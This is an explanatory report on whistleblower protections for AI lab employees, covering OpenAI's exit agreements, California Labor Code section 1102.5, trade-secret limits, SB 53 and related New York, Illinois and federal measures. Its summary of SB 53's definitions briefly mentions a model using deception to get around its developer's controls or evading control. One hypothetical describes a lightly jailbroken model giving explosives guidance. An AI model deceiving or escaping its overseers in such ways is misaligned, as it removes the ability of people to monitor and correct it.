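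Being ordered to keep quiet does not give a fired employee a claim either. In *Ed Rachal Foundation v. D'Unger* (2006), a manager told Claude D'Unger to drop his concerns about how a ranch foreman treated migrants. D'Unger contacted the authorities anyway, and the foundation that owned the ranch fired him. A jury awarded him about $364,000 in lost wages, but the Supreme Court of Texas reversed the award because staying silent about a suspected crime is not usually a crime. A Texas engineer whose manager says not to tell the regulator is in the same position, unless a more specific law applies, such as the federal rules on securities whistleblowers.

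### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees in any state may also have signed agreements that restrict what they can say. In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of an agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. According to her reporting, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it barred them from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which Nordot, citing Vox, described as "likely worth millions of dollars". Gizmodo reported that some had only a week to decide.

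Vested equity is pay an employee has already earned, and at AI labs it is a large part of total pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. A departing OpenAI employee could therefore have had to choose between the right to criticize the company and much of what they had earned there.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized within days. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that Altman's signature was on some of the documents containing it. According to Business Insider, the language had been standard since 2019. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed it about a month before the story broke.

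OpenAI then released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether every former employee had received the message and pointed out that anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so.

The dispute continued in July 2024, when OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) recounts the complaint. The employees alleged that the company's agreements required them to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that Congress provides for whistleblowers. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct reports to the agency, but it concerns violations of securities law. Bullock and Arnold note that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had let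 it propose such terms, and that any other lab could propose them too.

### When a contract conflicts with section 1102.5

Section 1102.5(a) forbids a California employer to "make, adopt, or enforce any rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations to the recipients the statute covers, but it does not mention contracts. The Institute for Law & AI argued that the same terms in an early draft of SB 53 would probably not cover an individual nondisclosure agreement unless it resulted from a broader company policy. The institute preferred the wording of a federal securities law, under which no "agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" can waive an employee's rights.

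On that reading, much depends on how the company uses the agreement. A form that every departing employee receives, like OpenAI's, looks like a policy, but a settlement that a lab negotiates with one researcher is harder to describe that way. SB 53 as enacted does mention contracts, but only for the employees it covers.

Subdivision (a) also protects only reports of violations, so an agreement that stops an employee from telling a regulator about a danger that breaks no law does not conflict with it.

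Courts sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce agreements that would silence whistleblowers. But an employee can't be sure a court will do so, and even a successful defense against a lawsuit can be expensive. One AI employee said in an anonymous survey, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, that using government channels would have "breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". The employee may have been wrong about the law, but that belief was enough to rule out a report. A company often risks little by writing a clause too broadly. If a court strikes it down, the company loses only a restriction it was never entitled to, and employees who never challenge the clause will still obey it. Securities law is an exception, because the SEC often brings charges over agreements that make no allowance for reports to it.

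### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. At an AI lab, trade secrets can include model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), training methods and perhaps unpublished test results.

Subdivision (g) of California Labor Code section 1102.5 exempts policies that implement the confidentiality of trade secrets, and employers' actions against employees who violate that confidentiality. Read literally, this could let a lab fire someone for including a trade secret in a confidential report to a regulator. The employee could answer that a disclosure the law permits does not violate confidentiality, and that subdivision (g) would otherwise remove much of the statute's protection in any technical industry. Reporting to a manager who already has access to the information is much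 safer.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that an employee can often reduce the risk by reporting that a model is dangerous without describing how the lab tested it, since the testing process may be a trade secret even if the finding is not. This does not always work, because a regulator may want evidence, and a lab could argue that an unreleased model's abilities are themselves secret.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity from being sued or prosecuted under trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. It does not itself prohibit the company from firing the employee.

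In Bullock and Arnold's example, a lab misrepresents its cyberattack tests. An employee who confidentially sends the real results to a consumer-protection agency is reporting suspected deception, so the immunity should apply. If the lab had published accurate results and released the model anyway, the employee would have no violation to suspect and probably no immunity. The word "solely" also creates a risk for an employee whose report combines a possible violation with a broader warning. Asking a lawyer whether the release breaks any law is safer, because that can reasonably count as investigating a suspected violation.

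This limit also weakens the laws of Illinois and New York. An Illinois employee might have a strong claim against a lab that fired them for reporting a danger that broke no law, and still face a trade-secret suit over the documents attached to the report. Illinois defines retaliation broadly enough that the employee could argue the suit is itself retaliation, but a state statute cannot take away the company's claim under federal law.

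### The case for secrecy

Employers have good reasons to want limits on disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights and algorithms by hiring the right employee. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. The public also has an interest in secrecy, because an employee who publishes details to prove that a model helps with a biological weapon could give those details to the people most likely to misuse them.

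These arguments are strongest against public disclosure. Even Ganz and Koch, who want much broader protection for AI whistleblowers, do not recommend protecting it, because US law has no precedent for doing so. The arguments are weaker against a confidential report to an official, although a careless agency could leak the report. Bullock and Arnold's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) therefore proposed a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures. The arguments hardly justify a clause like OpenAI's, which barred criticism based on facts that were already public.

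Wilson and colleagues add that there are few known cases of whistleblowers harming a company by revealing its trade secrets. In the cases they found, the secrets were part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood-testing technology did not work. They propose extending the federal immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare, as long as the employee gives it only to oversight bodies. An employee could then show a regulator evidence of a danger that breaks no law, but publishing that evidence or passing it to a competitor would remain illegal.

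## What did California's SB 53 add, and for whom?

SB 53 lets safety staff at the companies that train the largest AI models report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. It also gives those companies new safety duties, and any of their employees can report a breach of those duties under section 1102.5. This second change is easier to overlook, but it covers many more employees.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put its whistleblower rules in Labor Code sections 1107 to 1107.2 and its safety duties in the Business and Professions Code. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together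 with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. xAI is probably a large developer too since its merger with SpaceX, because the revenue test counts affiliates. The act can also bind a company whose computing totals are not public. Anthropic wrote that the bill would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

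### Who is a covered employee?

Section 1107 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident can be:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death, injury or property loss;
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
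- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody yet knows how far this definition extends. The Institute for Law & AI says it could cover everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the few safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. The institute expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to qualify. A product engineer who happens to discover a catastrophic risk probably does not qualify.

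Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by giving each of them a written notice every year that they acknowledge. An employee who has acknowledged a written notice has good evidence that the company considered them covered.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger before it causes any harm. The act's list of incidents determines whose job is covered. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* misread the act when it reported that most warnings are protected only after someone has died or suffered injury.

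### What can a covered employee report?

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act's safety duties or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. In the second case, the employee does not have to identify a broken law.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

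- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can find in similar form elsewhere and risks from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

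The act therefore protects a safety tester who reports the open release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and kill hundreds of people. Devin Kim, who was on xAI's safety team when the company fired him, could have relied on this rule for similar warnings if the act had been in force. But the danger in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example still falls outside the definition, because human users would direct the attacks and the expected damage is only tens of millions of dollars.

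The Institute for Law & AI worries that these thresholds will discourage reports, since few people can calculate the harm from a new kind of risk. It also notes that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events without meeting the single-incident rule. But the employee needs only reasonable cause, not a precise forecast. Evidence that a model gives expert help with a contagious pathogen should be enough, while a danger that might kill a few dozen people is much less likely to qualify.

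### Recipients, contracts and court orders

A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This list is shorter than the one in section 1102.5, which includes every government agency. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law to the state's Office of Emergency Services has no protection under section 1107.1, even though companies must send their own incident reports there. Reporting to a compliance officer is also risky if the officer is neither the employee's superior nor a covered employee.

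Covered employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, whose staff must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

SB 53 restricts contracts more than the general law does. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making a report that section 1107.1 protects. It also may not enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a report that section 1102.5 protects. This second ban does not mention enforcement, so it might not apply to agreements that employees signed before 2026. Neither ban covers statements to the press, so a clause like OpenAI's could still forbid public criticism.

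Section 1107.1 has no trade-secret exemption like the one in section 1102.5(g), but the federal trade-secret immunity still does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. The company must update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation, and must share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation case. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the act does not forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report, which is easier if only a small group can use the channel. Someone who reports an honest but unreasonable fear could therefore lose their anonymity and have no retaliation claim.

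SB 53 uses the same rule of proof as the general law. An employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before trial, for example to stop a dismissal. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, but must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The judge can also keep the order in force during an appeal. Employees who sue under section 1102.5 can seek similar orders. Speed matters in this industry because, as Ganz and Koch point out, many employees are not US citizens and can lose their visas along with their jobs.

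### New duties that any employee can report on

SB 53 turned several voluntary safety commitments, which section 1102.5 does not cover, into legal duties:

- A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must follow it.
- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments.
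- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements in good faith are exempt.

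Breaking any of these duties violates a state statute, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5 to a manager or any government agency. Section 1107.1(j) confirms this by preserving the rights of "employees who are not covered employees" to report violations of the act.

This gives employees outside the safety team an indirect way to warn about a catastrophic risk. Suppose a lab's framework rules out releasing a model that helps with biological weapons unless it has certain safeguards, and the lab releases one without them. A product engineer who cites test results to report that the model is dangerous has no protection under either section. If the engineer uses the same results to report that the lab broke its framework, section 1102.5 applies. The federal trade-secret immunity should also apply.

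The incident rule can work the same way. If a lab fails to report that a model deceived its developers to escape monitoring, an employee can report that failure and thereby reveal the incident. But employees may not know what the company has already told the state.

The value of this route depends heavily on what companies promise. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. A lab can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

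After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier AI. Its draft report seemed to favor protecting reports of dangers only when the company had also violated its own policies. In April 2025 Bullock and Arnold warned the group that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, and recommended the federal danger standard instead. They also asked the group to discuss section 1102.5, since another law about reporting violations would be redundant unless it added to that section. SB 53 partly follows this advice, because covered employees can report a catastrophic risk even when there has been no violation. Other employees still have less to report if their company's framework is vague.

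### Four reports compared

The table shows how both statutes apply to a large frontier developer in California if each person reports confidentially to the Attorney General and the contractor is genuinely self-employed.

| What the person reports | Covered employee | Another employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company broke its safety framework | Protected by sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected |
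| A catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Protected by section 1107.1 | Not protected | Not protected |
| A model helps with conventional explosives, and the company lied about its tests | Danger not protected; lie probably protected by section 1102.5 | Danger not protected; lie probably protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected |
| A model causes emotional harm to users | Protected only if another law is broken | Protected only if another law is broken | Not protected |

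The explosives case comes from the Institute for Law & AI, which used it to criticize an early draft of SB 53. In it, tests show that a lightly jailbroken model can give very effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks, but the lab hides this and publishes false statements about the results. The danger still falls outside the enacted law because the list of weapons does not include conventional explosives, so the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk may not apply either. An employee would do better to report the lie as a deceptive business practice, or as a false statement about the framework if the framework covers explosives.

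Gantt, a Harvard Law School student writing for the labor-law site OnLabor, called SB 53 a step in the right direction but too narrow. He gave the example of an employee who reports that a model creates emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. Such harm would not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, however many users it affected.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for the firing, concerns like these would generally fall outside SB 53's danger rule, even when raised by an executive whose job is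 safety.

Contractors' coverage is somewhat uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises developers to review their contractor agreements because California defines "employee" and joint employment broadly. Outside evaluation firms are in a weaker position. Ganz and Koch note in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a nondisclosure agreement can stop such a firm from telling a regulator about a danger the lab has ignored.

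### Why lawmakers narrowed the bill

The March 2025 draft protected all employees of the developers it covered, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI read an early draft as also covering contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and called this close to ideal. Legislators later removed contractors and limited the danger rule to covered employees. They also narrowed the causes of danger that the rule covers, dropping cyberattacks that humans direct.

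Two other changes broadened the bill. The threshold fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The ban on silencing employees now covers contracts, which the institute had criticized the draft for omitting.

Much of the narrowing happened between September 2 and September 5, 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had cited the risk of bad publicity and leaked trade secrets. He said that protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

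Three business groups objected to any special whistleblower rule for AI, in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They argued that existing law covered AI safety, and that researchers disagree too much about risk for "danger" to be a clear standard. The first argument is weak because the state law they cited, section 6310, covers workplace hazards, not dangers to the public. The second is stronger, but Illinois and New York already apply a similar standard to every industry.

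Protecting trade secrets is a weak argument against confidential reports, and it does not justify excluding contractors who have already seen the secrets. Limiting the rule to safety staff is easier to defend, since they are most likely to judge a catastrophic risk correctly.

### What happens after a report

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement, but these penalties do not cover retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, so a protected warning may lead to no action.

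In a survey of lab employees that Ganz and Koch cite, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

Starting in January 2027, the act requires the Attorney General to publish anonymized, combined information each year about covered employees' reports. These figures will give some indication of how much safety staff use the law, but they will not include reports that stay inside companies or those that other employees make under section 1102.5.

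### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar safety duties on frontier developers from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, had its own whistleblower protections, but the San Francisco Public Press reported that New York will rely on its existing law instead. That law may serve employees better than SB 53 does, because its danger standard has no 50-person threshold and it covers many contractors. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already protects reports of dangers and will also cover reports of SB 315 breaches.

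A federal law could extend protection to every state. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties. It would cover employees and independent contractors, and is not limited to frontier developers. It would protect reports of violations of federal law, of security flaws that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and of a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger". Workers could not waive these rights by contract. Gantt prefers the bill to SB 53 because it would cover his emotional-harm example.

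Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out contracted evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI laws. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, showed that the Senate had taken no action on the bill since sending it to a committee in May 2025.

Congress could also weaken SB 53. A House proposal would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would place a duty of care on AI companies.

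Section 1102.5 would probably survive such a law, because it is a general employment statute. But if Congress removed the duty to follow a safety framework, breaking one would no longer violate the law, and employees outside the safety team would lose most of the protection SB 53 gave them. A federal duty of care could replace part of that protection, since section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law.
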